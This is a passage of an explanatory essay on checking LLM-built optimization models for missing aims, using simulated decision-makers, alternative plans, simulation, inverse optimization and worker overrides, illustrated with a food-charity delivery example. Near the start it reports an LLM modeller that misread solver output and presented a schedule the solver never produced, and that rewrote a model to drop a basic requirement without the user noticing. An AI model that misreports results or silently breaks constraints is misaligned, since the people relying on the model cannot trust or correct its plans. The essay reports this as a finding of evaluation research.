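Drossman and colleagues also compared four designs of the AI modeller, again with GPT-4.1. One imitated a general chatbot that knew nothing about the district and wrote its own code. It found the best schedule in 31.4% of conversations. Its conversations were also the longest, averaging 8.8 turns. It often tried schedules one by one, which would not work with hundreds of schools, instead of building an optimization model.

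Giving the LLM a description of the problem and a basic model raised the rate to 50.2%. Converting the solver's output into a readable timetable raised it to 54.8%, because the LLM had sometimes misread the raw numbers and presented a schedule the solver hadn't produced. Replacing free coding with the four tools raised it to 65.1%.

Free coding also led to errors that the decision-maker could not detect. In one conversation, the LLM offered to see what would happen if some schools got no start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the LLM rewrote the model so that the McCoppin preschool could go without one. A person's reaction to a plan can't correct the model if they don't realize the plan breaks a basic rule.

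The researchers repeated the comparison with an older and a newer LLM. The table shows how often each design found the best schedule:

| LLM | With description and tools | As a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.1% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5 | 63.3% | 44.7% |

The general chatbot design improved with each model generation, while the tailored design stopped improving after GPT-4.1. With GPT-5, the tailored design ran the solver about twice as often per conversation but didn't find the best schedule more often. Drossman and colleagues had written its instructions and tools for GPT-4.1, and they think adapting them to GPT-5 could help. OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so the general chatbot may have caught up further. Still, the results suggest that exploring more schedules is not enough by itself to find out what someone wants.

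### Why acceptance is weak evidence

With the best design and GPT-4.1, about a third of the conversations ended before the simulated person reached the best schedule. The tool reported that the person had reached it in 284 conversations, and the person ended the other 153. (These published counts add up to one more than the 436 conversations.) The simulated people had instructions never to stop before reaching the best schedule, but some stopped because they were satisfied and others because they saw no way to make progress.

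Most of these people ended up with something better than the starting proposal. Since the average score overall was 0.93, the unsuccessful conversations must have averaged about 0.8. But if a chatbot had treated the end of a conversation as proof that the model matched the person's aim, it would have been wrong about one time in three.

Real decision-makers have no tool that shows when they have reached the best possible plan. A manager who accepts 70 town parcels and 15 village parcels may never learn that 60 and 20 was available. The closest case in the experiment was a vague speaker who learned only whether a schedule was the best one, which is still more than the manager knows. These conversations succeeded 44.0% of the time.

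Fatigue and habit can also end a conversation early. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) draws on a 1997 review by Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius, who had run such sessions with real people. They found that people often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied or tired, or because they weigh losses more heavily than gains. People also make mistakes, return to plans they had rejected, and discover preferences as they go. The plan they choose can depend on where they started and what they saw before choosing.

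The charity's manager might start from the plan with 80 town parcels and 10 village parcels, and see every additional village parcel as costing two households in town. Starting from 20 town parcels and 40 village parcels, the same manager might see every cut in the villages as a loss. The two conversations could end with different plans, and the manager could sincerely accept both. (Whether there was a settled preference before the conversation is a deeper question, which comes later.)

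### Criteria outside the conversation

Ceyhan built ParetoChat at the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway for choices with several conflicting objectives. The user asks for a plan in ordinary words, and an LLM turns the request into solver settings, such as weights, priorities, targets or limits on the objectives. In one example, the user saw a delivery plan that cost €9,000 and averaged 36 minutes per delivery, then one that cost €25,000 and averaged 34 minutes. The user found the extra cost too high and asked for something in between. The LLM limited both objectives to the range between the two plans, and the solver found a plan that cost €14,000 and averaged 35 minutes.

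Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with simulated decision-makers who could learn the value of a plan only by looking at it. They examined about five to seven plans on average, compared with 9 to 25 for two older interactive methods. This saved effort, but they often missed the best plan. On problems with three objectives and a simple weighted sum as the hidden value, they found it in 1 of 30 runs. When Ceyhan had them continue for at least 15 rounds, they looked at about 11 plans and found the best one in 9 of 30 runs. With four objectives, the number of successful runs rose from 5 to 7. A person who stops after a few rounds may therefore have much more searching to do, though continuing doesn't guarantee finding the best plan.

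The LLM can also misread an objection. In a case with 449 real orders and 284 couriers, the user asked for the smallest possible total delivery delay. The LLM gave delivery delay a weight of 0.8 and the other two objectives 0.1 each, which led to a delay of 288 minutes. The user asked again how low it could go, and got the same weights and the same plan. After a third request, the LLM raised the weight to 0.9, which reduced the delay to 285 minutes. The LLM put delivery delay strictly first only after the user named the technical method, lexicographic optimization, and the delay stayed at 285 minutes. ParetoChat displays its settings so that users can catch such misreadings, but this helps only those who know what the settings mean.

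ParetoChat can adjust only the objectives that someone has set up beforehand. It relies on these covering everything relevant, and Ceyhan acknowledges that it does not systematically detect hidden criteria. If the charity's only objectives were total parcels and driving hours, and a manager asked for more village deliveries, ParetoChat would change the weights on those two objectives, even though neither represents village deliveries. It also has no procedure for groups.

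A loop that can add any constraint avoids this limit, but the person must still notice that something is wrong. The charity's plans list parcels but not how long each trip takes. In winter, when village trips take 3 hours, the revised plan needs 120 hours of work, 10 more than the original. Correcting the fault the manager could see has therefore made the hidden one worse. A driver who saw the plan could point this out at once, but only the manager is in the conversation.

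## Varying the weights, the plan and the model to expose missing aims

One plan was enough to remind the charity's manager of the villages, but other aims may come to mind only when the manager compares plans that differ in ways nobody thought to ask about. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, Brill (1979) argued that planners should use models for such comparisons instead of expecting "the answer" from them. Because models leave out important parts of a planning problem, Brill thought they should supply contrasting options, help people evaluate and develop those options, and stimulate creativity.

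Brill also argued that the best plan may look inferior by the model's own measures. A plan is inferior if another plan is better on one objective and no worse on the rest. Suppose the charity treats town parcels and village parcels as two objectives. Delivering 60 in town and 15 in the villages is then inferior, because the charity could deliver 60 and 20. But the inferior plan takes only 90 hours, and the manager may want the drivers to spend the other 10 hours checking on elderly people who live alone. If so, a planner who looks only at plans that are not inferior will miss the one the manager would choose.

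### Changing the weights

The easiest way to get a second plan is to change how much each objective counts. For the charity, the recommendation changes from 80 town parcels and 10 village parcels to 20 town parcels and 40 village parcels when w, the weight of a village parcel, rises above 2.

The manager therefore only has to decide whether a village parcel is worth more than two town parcels. Whether it is worth 1.2 or 1.8 makes no difference. Varying w also exposes a judgement that nobody made deliberately, since a model that maximizes the total number of parcels gives both kinds of parcel equal weight (w = 1).

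But no weight makes the manager's preferred plan of 60 and 20 the single best one. At best, it ties with other plans when w is exactly 2. An analyst who tried weights of 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3 would conclude that the charity has two plans to choose from.

### Why one change at a time is not enough

Analysts often change one number and hold the rest fixed. (The same technique can test whether a model is correct, but here the question is whether the recommendation would change.) This can miss interactions. Suppose the manager is unsure how much a village parcel should count, and the drivers think they could cut the time per village parcel to 1.25 hours by grouping their trips:

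| Worth of a village parcel (w) | Hours per village parcel | Town parcels | Village parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 80 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 80 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 80 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 50 | 40 |

The town comes first after either change alone, but the villages come first after both together. An analyst who tested the changes only separately would report that putting the town first was a safe choice.

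People can make the same mistake with parts of a plan. Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives to flexibly explore*, point out that onshore and offshore wind farms may be able to replace each other, but that doesn't mean a country can affordably do without both.

Testing every combination of values soon becomes impractical, since ten numbers with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations. These combinations also vary only the numbers already in the model.

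### Looking for plans that are nearly as good

Another method keeps the data fixed and uses the solver to find a different plan. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) observed in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* that many plans can be almost equally good on the aims in the model yet differ drastically in practice. Some may be much better on aims the model lacks.

For the charity, the method works like this:

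1. Solve the model as usual. The optimal value is 90 parcels.
2. Choose a slack, which is how much worse than the optimum a plan may be. With a slack of 10%, a plan must deliver at least 81 parcels. Add this as a constraint, t + v ≥ 81, and keep all the others.
3. Replace the objective with one that steers away from the first plan. That plan relied mainly on town parcels, so the solver now looks for the plan with the fewest of them. It returns 62 town parcels and 19 village parcels.
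4. Repeat with a different objective until there are a few contrasting plans. Asking for the fewest village parcels, for example, gives 80 in town and 1 in the villages.

For a model that minimizes cost, let f(x) be the cost of plan x, f* the lowest possible cost and ε the slack. Each decision xᵢ gets a penalty pᵢ, which is high if earlier plans relied on it. The solver then has to

minimize Σ pᵢxᵢ subject to f(x) ≤ (1 + ε)f*

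and to all the original constraints.

The plan with a single village parcel takes only 82 hours, which leaves 18 spare. A manager who notices the spare hours may remember wanting the drivers to visit elderly people. No positive weight could have produced this plan, because it is inferior on the aims already in the model.

The other alternative, 62 and 19, is one village parcel short of what the manager wants. The slack determines how far the search can go:

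| Slack | Fewest parcels allowed | Town parcels | Village parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89 | 78 | 11 |
| 10% | 81 | 62 | 19 |
| 12% | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 20% | 72 | 44 | 28 |
| 30% | 63 | 26 | 37 |

The manager's plan delivers 11.1% fewer parcels than the optimum, so any smaller slack rules it out. A much larger slack allows it, but the solver then returns a more extreme plan instead. Missing the manager's exact plan matters less if the manager treats the alternatives as prompts. Someone who sees a plan of 62 and 19 next to one of 80 and 10 could easily ask whether the villages could have 20. With a slack of 2%, the two plans are so alike that the manager might never think to ask.

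Brill, Chang and Hopkins tried their version, called Hop, Skip and Jump, on a land-use model from a regional planning commission. The alternatives met the targets for the objectives in the model, but their land-use patterns differed drastically. In *Methods for generating alternative solutions to water resources planning problems*, Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981) also applied a random search method, among others, to a wastewater treatment system.

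Asking the solver for the second-best plan and then the third-best would teach the charity's manager nothing, because these would be plans with 89 parcels, such as 79 and 10 or 80 and 9. Hopkins, Brill and Wong (1981), in *Generating Alternative Solutions for Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems*, explain that people can apply knowledge they can't put into a model only if the plans differ visibly in the respects that knowledge covers. They suggest that about half of the decisions might have to differ if the missing aims matter as much as the ones in the model and depend as strongly on the decisions. Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, later presented experimental evidence that people working with a computer decide better when they see a few different alternatives than when they see similar ones, such as sensitivity analysis might produce.

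### What energy planners have found

The method has spread quickly among energy planners in recent years, although most studies still recommend a single cheapest plan. Very different energy systems can cost almost the same. Lombardi and colleagues compared six studies and found that allowing costs to rise by 2% was enough to change wind capacity by up to 47% and solar capacity by up to 68%, as a share of the cheapest plan's total renewable capacity.

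Planners usually choose a slack between 2% and 20%. Lombardi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this range is narrow. It comes mainly from how far Britain's energy system has departed from the cheapest path and from early trials with the public.

Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues ran one of these trials in Longyearbyen, an Arctic town on Svalbard that used to run on coal (*Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, 2025). They computed 56,050 workable energy systems that cost up to 125% more than the cheapest. 126 residents then designed their own systems using sliders for wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. Whenever a resident moved one slider, the program adjusted the ranges of the others to allow only workable systems and showed the effect on costs, emissions and other measures.

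The median resident chose a system that cost 91% more than the cheapest. When the researchers asked afterwards how much extra cost would be acceptable, the median answer was 15%. A slack of 20%, which allows only systems costing up to 20% more than the cheapest, would have excluded most of the systems the residents chose.

The choices probably overstate what people would pay. Norway heavily subsidizes the town, so some residents may have assumed that somebody else would cover the cost. Most sessions lasted only 5 to 20 minutes, and everyone started from the same arbitrary design, which may have influenced the designs they settled on. But the residents clearly cared about more than cost. When asked for their priorities, 69% of them named emissions, 49% vulnerability to disruption, 47% the price of electricity and 25% the total cost of the system.

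Residents also asked for options the sliders didn't offer, including coal, nuclear power, geothermal energy and lower consumption. Vågerö and colleagues had excluded coal because of climate policy, and nuclear power because even small reactors would be too big for the town. They agreed that lower consumption would be an interesting option to add. Seeing the alternatives helped residents notice what was missing, as Brill had hoped.

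Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, asked people what they cared about before generating any plans. They studied the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. They interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff and a climate campaigner, and derived 11 criteria from the interviews, such as investment cost, land use and the number of fuel deliveries by truck. For each criterion they could link to particular technologies, they had the solver use as much or as little of those technologies as possible, with a slack of 1% to 30%.

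This produced 691 plans, including the cheapest one and some made the usual way, by varying one technology at a time. On four of the criteria, the plans based on people's aims covered a clearly wider range than the plans made the usual way.

The researchers asked 11 participants about trade-offs between the criteria, then used a formula to rank all 691 plans for each of them, so nobody had to read every plan. The cheapest plan, which was the model's optimum, came between about 50th and 200th. Dozens of plans ranked above it for every participant, but roughly 490 or more ranked below it. An optimum can therefore be better than most alternatives even when it is not what people want.

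No plan ranked in the top tenth for all 11 participants. But every plan in anyone's top tenth made full use of a deep geothermal plant and of waste heat from the university's data centre, so people who disagreed about the rest could start from those two heat sources.

Participants also largely rejected the idea that a good result on one criterion can fully make up for a bad result on another. A weighted sum assumes that it can, so it would have misrepresented these people even with different weights, as it does the charity's manager.

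### Several models instead of one

All of these alternatives come from a single model. In *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models*, Straitouri, Kim and Tambe (2026) propose having an LLM write many models and showing the decision-maker a selection, which they call a portfolio.

The LLM acts as a generator, which writes some models with higher probability than others, and as an evaluator, which ranks them by how well they fit the description. The portfolio consists of the top-ranked models, added in order until their combined probability reaches 1 − α, where the user chooses α.

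Suppose the LLM writes the charity's original model with probability 0.6, a model with a minimum for the villages with probability 0.3, and a model without the hours limit with probability 0.1. With α at 0.2, the portfolio's combined probability must be at least 0.8. If the evaluator ranks the models from most to least likely, the portfolio includes the first two, and the manager sees a plan with 10 village parcels next to one with more. If the evaluator wrongly ranks the model without the hours limit first and the one with the village minimum last, the first two reach only 0.7, so the portfolio includes all three. A bad ranking tends to make the portfolio longer rather than exclude likely models.

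To state a guarantee, Straitouri and colleagues assume that the decision-maker could rank all possible models from best to worst. The coverage of a portfolio with k models is the share of the person's k favourite models that it contains. They prove that:

- if the evaluator ranks the models exactly as the person would, coverage is 1
- if the generator never gives a worse model a higher probability than a better one, and α is below ½, coverage is greater than (1 − 2α)/k, however bad the evaluator is

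With a good generator, the portfolio is guaranteed only to contain at least one of the person's k favourite models, because (1 − 2α)/k is less than 1/k. In a portfolio of ten, that could be the tenth best. Under the same assumptions, a generator this good gives the person's favourite the highest probability, and an evaluator this good ranks it first. Showing the manager just two models, the most probable and the top-ranked, would therefore include the favourite in either case, barring ties.

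In simulations, coverage was much better than the guarantee. Average coverage stayed above 1 − α for any α below ½, even when the generator only roughly followed the person's ranking.

Straitouri and colleagues also tested real models on 25 word problems. GPT-5.4 nano, a small LLM, wrote 50 models for each problem and scored them. The researchers compared portfolios of two to eight models with random selections of the same size. GPT-5.4, a stronger LLM, judged the models with access to the correct solution. On average, it rated the worst model in a portfolio higher than the worst in a random selection. Ranking the models by GPT-5.4 nano's scores produced better portfolios than ranking them by its probabilities.

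This is useful evidence that the method filters out bad models, but weak evidence about whether it exposes missing aims. Eight copies of one correct model would have received a perfect score, because nothing in the method requires the models to differ. No decision-maker looked at the portfolios either. A village minimum that the description doesn't mention should usually be both improbable and poorly ranked, so a model that contains it is the first candidate for exclusion.

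### Too many plans with the same gaps

Hopkins and colleagues wanted only a few alternatives because an analyst can't cope with many. Energy studies now typically produce hundreds, according to *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Summaries of them can mislead. For example, with a slack of 10%, the charity can deliver between 62 and 80 parcels in town and between 1 and 19 in the villages. A manager who reads those ranges might ask for both maximums, 80 and 19, which would take 118 hours.

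Counting how often something appears among the alternatives is no safer. If nine out of ten include a heat pump, that may only reflect how the researchers searched. Lau and colleagues point out that appearing often doesn't make heat pumps more practical or more likely.

Their remedy is to let people move between plans. If a model has only linear formulas and allows fractions, any weighted average of two workable plans is also workable, and a computer can find such mixtures in seconds. The charity's manager could combine two-thirds of the plan with 80 and 10 with one-third of the plan with 20 and 40 to get exactly 60 and 20. So the two plans the analyst found by changing the weights would have been enough if someone had also offered the manager the plans in between.

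Generating the plans can be slow for large models. *A Parallelized Cutting-Plane Algorithm for Computationally Efficient Modelling to Generate Alternatives* (Lau, Pecci and Jenkins, 2025) uses a model of the US electricity system with 14.3 million variables. A thorough search means solving such a model several hundred times, and with a slack of 10% the solver progressed much more slowly than when looking for the cheapest plan. Lau, Pecci and Jenkins developed a faster method that divides the work among many computers. The charity's model is too small for this to matter.

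A more serious problem is that the alternatives inherit the gaps in the model. Several people in Bochum had named technical reliability as important, but the energy model didn't represent it, so neither the search nor the ranking took it into account. If the charity's model lacks the hours limit, its optimal value is 120, and every plan within 10% of that takes at least 136 hours. If village trips take 3 hours in winter, the plan with 62 and 19 needs 119 hours, more than the original plan. A portfolio of models can have the same problem, because every model in it starts from a description that gives the time for a village trip as 2 hours.

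The model's variables also limit how the alternatives can differ. Lombardi and colleagues criticize earlier energy studies for varying national totals, such as the amount of wind power, while paying too little attention to where the turbines would go, which is what people argue about. The charity's model has one variable for all the villages, so no plan the solver generates will show the manager that the most remote village gets nothing.

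## Judging the model by its decisions: simulation, past choices and use

A week of actual deliveries would reveal the neglected village, which is a reason to judge a model by how its decisions turn out. The argument is as old as operations research. During the Second World War, the Allies mounted anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships. The guns were expensive and shot down the attacker in only 4% of attacks, so they looked like a poor investment. Analysts then checked what happened to the ships. According to Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic*, firing at a level bomber cut the chance that the ship would sink from 25% to 10%, and the results for dive-bombers were similar. The ships kept their guns because even a shot that missed could spoil the pilot's aim.

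The guns may not explain the whole difference, because this was not an experiment and the crews who fired may have been the ones who saw the aircraft in time. Still, counting ships instead of aircraft reversed the conclusion.

The same thing happened with convoys. Large convoys lost a smaller share of their ships, because an attack sank about as many ships in a large convoy as in a small one, and submarines found large convoys only slightly more easily. Counting only the ships sunk per attack made small convoys seem better, because they were faster. Anyone who judges a model by its results has to choose which results to count, and can choose as badly as someone writing an objective function.

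### Playing the plan out

A simulation can show some results before anyone drives anywhere. (Simulated decision-makers imitate the person who wants the plan, whereas this kind of simulation imitates the world in which people carry it out.) For the charity, it would work like this:

1. Take the recommended plan, 80 town parcels and 10 village parcels, and keep it fixed.
2. Draw conditions that the model did not assume, such as an icy week in which a village parcel takes 3 hours.
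3. Play the week out. The drivers deliver one parcel after another until the 100 hours run out.
4. Score the week on measures outside the objective function, such as how many households expected a parcel and didn't get one.
5. Repeat for many weeks, then do the same for other plans.

The plan needs 110 hours in an icy week, so the order of the deliveries affects which parcels get delivered. Drivers who start in town have time for only 6 village parcels and deliver 86 parcels in all. The optimization model doesn't specify an order, but whoever writes the simulation has to choose one.

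| Plan (town and village) | Normal week | Icy week, town first | Icy week, villages first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 10 | 90 delivered | 86 delivered, 4 missed | 80 delivered, 10 missed |
| 80 and 6 | 86 delivered | 86 delivered | 86 delivered |
| 60 and 20 | 80 delivered | 73 delivered, 7 missed | 60 delivered, 20 missed |

If half the weeks are icy and the drivers start in town, the original plan averages 88 parcels, two more than the cautious plan of 80 and 6. But it also lets down four village households every icy week. The objective value doesn't show this, and the manager may care about it more than about the two extra parcels.

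Analysts at Eastman Chemical checked an optimization model and then fed its results into a simulation that added uncertainty, risks and practical rules, according to INFORMS's *Simulation as an implementation/support platform for O.R* (2012). They showed users both sets of results and revised the model, the simulation or both until the whole team felt confident. The article recommends this mainly for large models with many stakeholders, because a detailed simulation takes a lot of extra work. It gives no figures on whether the decisions improved, and a team can be confident in a plan that later fails.

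### When the simulation has the same error

If the charity's manager also asks the LLM for a simulation, it will contain the same wrong village time, as would a reference model written from the same description. The simulated drivers will therefore deliver all 90 parcels in exactly 100 hours, even in January.

Adding random variation helps a little. If village times vary around 2 hours, many simulated weeks will run over because the plan has no spare time. The manager would learn that the plan is fragile, but the simulation would still make a typical January look much better than it is.

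The simulation therefore needs information from another source, such as the drivers' logs. The manager could also test the simulation on a past week, such as one from last January. If that week's deliveries took 110 hours and the simulation gives 100 for the same deliveries, it isn't yet accurate enough to use for judging decisions.

### Running the model against a trusted partner

Sometimes the results of a model's decisions depend on another organization's model. Suppose a food bank packs the parcels and the charity delivers them. They have to agree on the numbers each week, but neither wants to reveal its costs. *OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) uses this kind of negotiation to test a model that an LLM has built.

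In each round, a coordinator sends both sides a proposed plan and a set of weights that reward or penalize asking for more. Each side's model returns the plan it scores highest, given those weights and a penalty for straying too far from the proposal. The coordinator averages the two plans to get the next proposal and adjusts the weights so that a side that asked for less than the average gets a larger reward for asking for more. This repeats until the two plans nearly match.

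OptiLoop has the LLM's model negotiate with a fixed, hand-written partner rather than with other LLM-built models. If raising the reward for a quantity lowers the amount in the model's proposal, something is wrong, even if the model runs without errors on its own. OptiLoop also checks whether the model's proposal is to do nothing and whether the two sides fail to converge, and it searches the code for faults such as a cost that appears in the data but not in the program. An LLM then accepts the model, patches the code or rewrites the formulation.

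Xu and colleagues at Amazon wrote 80 supply-chain scenarios by hand and kept 40 for testing. They counted a model's objective as right if its value was within 0.1% of a hand-written reference, and the joint plan as right if it was within 0.1% of the best possible plan.

| Version | Objective right | Joint plan right | Average error in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 45.0% | 48.0% | 16.4% |
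| With checks that the model runs on its own | 66.0% | 68.5% | 15.3% |
| With negotiation, code checks and repair | 80.0% | 80.0% | 12.2% |
| With lessons from the training scenarios as well | 93.0% | 89.0% | 3.5% |

The negotiation accounts for only part of the increase from 66% to 80%. The version with only basic checks got the objective wrong in 13 scenarios. Code checks alone corrected 4 of these, the negotiation alone 5, and the two together 8. Letting the system reuse earlier lessons also reduced the average error much more than adding the negotiation did.

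A short negotiation tests only the plans that come up in it. Some of the remaining faulty models had errors, such as wrong overtime costs, but behaved sensibly near the plans they were tested on. Others came from descriptions with several reasonable readings, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the negotiation can't always determine which one the business intended. The method also needs a partner model that someone already trusts. A large company taking on a new supplier may have one, but the charity probably doesn't.

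### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Even a model with no systematic error will tend to overestimate the value of the option it ranks highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain why in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are equally good, and an analyst estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, and the error in that estimate is usually positive. On average, the winning estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error (exactly 3 ÷ (2√π)).

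For example, suppose the charity tries three ways of grouping its trips. Each would deliver 90 parcels a week, but each estimate has a standard error of 4. The one with the highest estimate will, on average, appear to deliver about 93.4 parcels a week, about 3.4 more than the manager will get.

The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that paper, replaced most of the figures for this case after a consultant noticed a mistake:

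| Gap between neighbouring true values (standard deviations) | Overestimate, as first published | Overestimate, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The mistake was in their simulation, which shows that a simulation used to check a model needs checking as much as the model does. Theirs gave the right overestimate for three equal options, the one case that is easy to check by other means, but wrong overestimates for nearly all other cases.

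Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected before seeing it. If options of this kind deliver m parcels on average, with a standard deviation of s between them, and the estimate has a standard error of e, then

adjusted estimate = m + s² ÷ (s² + e²) × (estimate − m)

Suppose m is 90 and s is 3. An estimate of 96 with a standard error of 4 becomes 90 + 0.36 × 6, or about 92. An estimate of 94 with a standard error of 1 becomes 90 + 0.9 × 4, or 93.6. The second option had the lower estimate but is the better choice, because its estimate is more reliable. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the analyst expects the same of every option, the adjustment lowers the winner's estimated value but doesn't change which option wins.

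*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, also stresses that a decision may be good even though its estimated value is too high. A decision that turns out worse than the model estimated is therefore weak evidence that the model has the wrong objective. The analyst can avoid much of this confusion by re-estimating the chosen option's value with new data, since the luck that got it chosen won't carry over.

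The adjustment doesn't help with the icy roads because it assumes that errors vary randomly between options. The charity's model uses the same wrong figure for every village parcel in every plan.

### Working backwards from past choices

If the charity has kept records, the manager's past decisions offer another test. Inverse optimization takes a plan that someone chose and looks for an objective that would make it the best one, reversing the usual process of finding the best plan for a given objective.

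Often no objective fits exactly. In a model with linear formulas, a plan that leaves something to spare on every limit can't be the best under any objective, because the solver could always move a little further in whichever direction the objective favours. Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in *Inverse Optimization*, therefore look for the objective that comes closest. They measure how far the chosen plan would have to move to become optimal, and compare that distance with a baseline:

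ρ = 1 − (smallest distance) ÷ (average distance)

The smallest distance is the distance to the nearest limit. The average covers all the limits in the model, counting only moves to permitted plans. If ρ is 1, some objective explains the choice perfectly. If ρ is 0, the best objective explains it no better than one picked at random from the candidates derived from the limits.

Suppose the manager has always chosen 60 town parcels and 20 village parcels, and the LLM's model lacks the hours limit. The model would allow up to 80 town parcels and 40 village parcels, so the manager's plan looks oddly low. The plan is 20 parcels from each upper limit, 60 from no town parcels and 20 from no village parcels. The average distance is 30, so ρ = 1 − 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.33. Chan and colleagues recommend leaving out objectives that make no sense, such as wanting to deliver less. That leaves only the two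 upper limits, and ρ falls to 0. Either way, the poor fit suggests something is missing from the model.

With the hours limit restored, the manager's plan uses exactly 100 hours and ρ is 1, a perfect fit. But the method has found the wrong objective, one that counts a village parcel as worth two town parcels, when the manager wants a minimum for the villages. Many other plans tie with the manager's at that weight, so the fit doesn't explain why the manager chose this one.

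More records of the same kind wouldn't help. The manager would choose 40 and 20 with 80 hours, and 80 and 20 with 120 hours. The same objective fits both choices exactly. The difference appears only when the delivery times change. In an icy week, the manager would choose 40 and 20, but a model that values a village parcel as much as two town parcels would recommend 80 and 6. Years of the same choice under the same conditions therefore give very little evidence of the manager's reason for it.

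### A better fit can be a worse explanation

Chan and colleagues' own example shows how far a good fit can mislead. They calculated a production plan from known hourly costs, disturbed it slightly, and then tried to recover the costs under looser and looser assumptions. These are some of the results, in dollars per hour:

| Assumptions about costs | Regular work | Idle time | Holding stock | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
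| The manager's initial beliefs | 6 | 24 | 2 | 0.426 |
| Idle time may be cheap | 6 | 0.0035 | 2 | 0.846 |
| Regular work may also cost more | 12 | 1.50 | 4 | 0.906 |
| None | 42 | 21 | 209,895 | 0.999 |
| True costs | 14 | 8 | 4 | |

The version with no assumptions fits best but gives an absurd cost for holding stock. Chan and colleagues suggest that a manager might settle for the third version. Even in that version, the estimated cost of idle time is less than a fifth of the true cost.

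Their second example is closer to a search for missing aims. They looked for goals that would explain the radiation plan a hospital had used for one prostate cancer patient. Two goals, limiting very high doses to the bladder and to the rectum, gave a ρ of 0.724. Adding the hip joints raised it only to 0.737. Adding the average dose to the bladder and rectum raised it to 0.947, and using all 18 candidate goals gave 0.948. The planners probably cared about the average doses or something closely related to them.

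Adding goals can never lower ρ, so a small rise means little, but a jump followed by a plateau is informative. The researchers still had to think of the 18 candidate goals, and fitting could not have revealed one that was missing from the list.

### An aim the model lacks, or a mistake?

Now suppose the records show 60 town parcels and 15 village parcels, which take only 90 hours. If distance is counted in parcels, ρ is about 0.85. The nearest plan that some objective can explain is 60 and 20, so the method assumes the manager meant to deliver five more village parcels and fell short.

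That may be right, but the manager may instead have kept the other 10 hours free for visits to elderly people, in which case the model is missing one of the manager's aims. Or the roads may have been bad. Chan and colleagues list similar reasons for what their production model leaves unexplained, including poor past planning, wrong costs and wrong demand forecasts. We can't tell from the size of the gap which explanation is true.

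The next step is to ask the manager, though people can invent good reasons for old habits. It also helps to check when the gap appears. If the spare hours disappear in weeks when a volunteer makes the visits, the visits were probably the reason. The manager can also compare the two plans side by side, and will usually want to use the 10 free hours if they were overlooked, but will object if they served another purpose.

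A regular pattern of choices alone doesn't show what the decision-maker wants, because people also repeat mistakes. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a talk about a field experiment with an automatic ordering system, describes store managers who constantly put off orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. The speakers attribute such behaviour to bias, but an inverse method would search for an objective that made it look sensible.

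### What workers do with recommendations

Once a model is in use, the cases where people don't follow its recommendations provide an ongoing test of it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm selects the box for each order and how to pack it. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times they couldn't or didn't want to follow complicated instructions exactly. Overall, the departures made packing slower.

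Sun and colleagues changed the algorithm instead of telling the workers to obey it. Their version predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for those packages in advance. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. For the packages it targeted, the new version reduced the share moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

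The old algorithm focused on filling boxes tightly and overlooked how people pack, which is a wrong assumption about the world. The workers' departures from the algorithm revealed this error, even though many of those departures weren't improvements. A departure can therefore be good evidence about the model even when it isn't a better decision.

Other studies are less favourable to human judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations on bail, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding them when past data were scarce or conditions very uncertain, but did harm when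 they were under pressure or had the wrong incentives.

Angelova and colleagues measured accuracy, so a judge would get no credit for serving any other aim. This matters a great deal for the charity, whose drivers might come back each week with four undelivered village parcels. They may have run out of time on icy roads, given the time to a family in trouble, or skipped the long drive because they dislike it. The model needs a new number in the first case and perhaps a new aim in the second, but it may need no change in the third. The records would show four missing parcels in every case, so the charity should also write down the reason and the hours.

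The charity could also test the overrides by following a randomly chosen half of the changes drivers proposed, ignoring the rest, and comparing the results. It would have to compare more than parcels, though, or the visit to the family would count as a failure.

These studies concern algorithms for packing, restocking and prediction. A model that an LLM has built from a one-paragraph description may have more gaps for workers to reveal. Tools such as *ORPilot* help put these models into regular use. *ORPilot* stores the model in a fixed format from which it can regenerate the solver code without the LLM, so an organization can run exactly the same model every week and compare the plans with what happened. But its automatic repairs respond to solver failures, so they miss problems that appear only when a plan is carried out, such as a driver getting stuck on an icy road.

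### Trying the plan on a small scale

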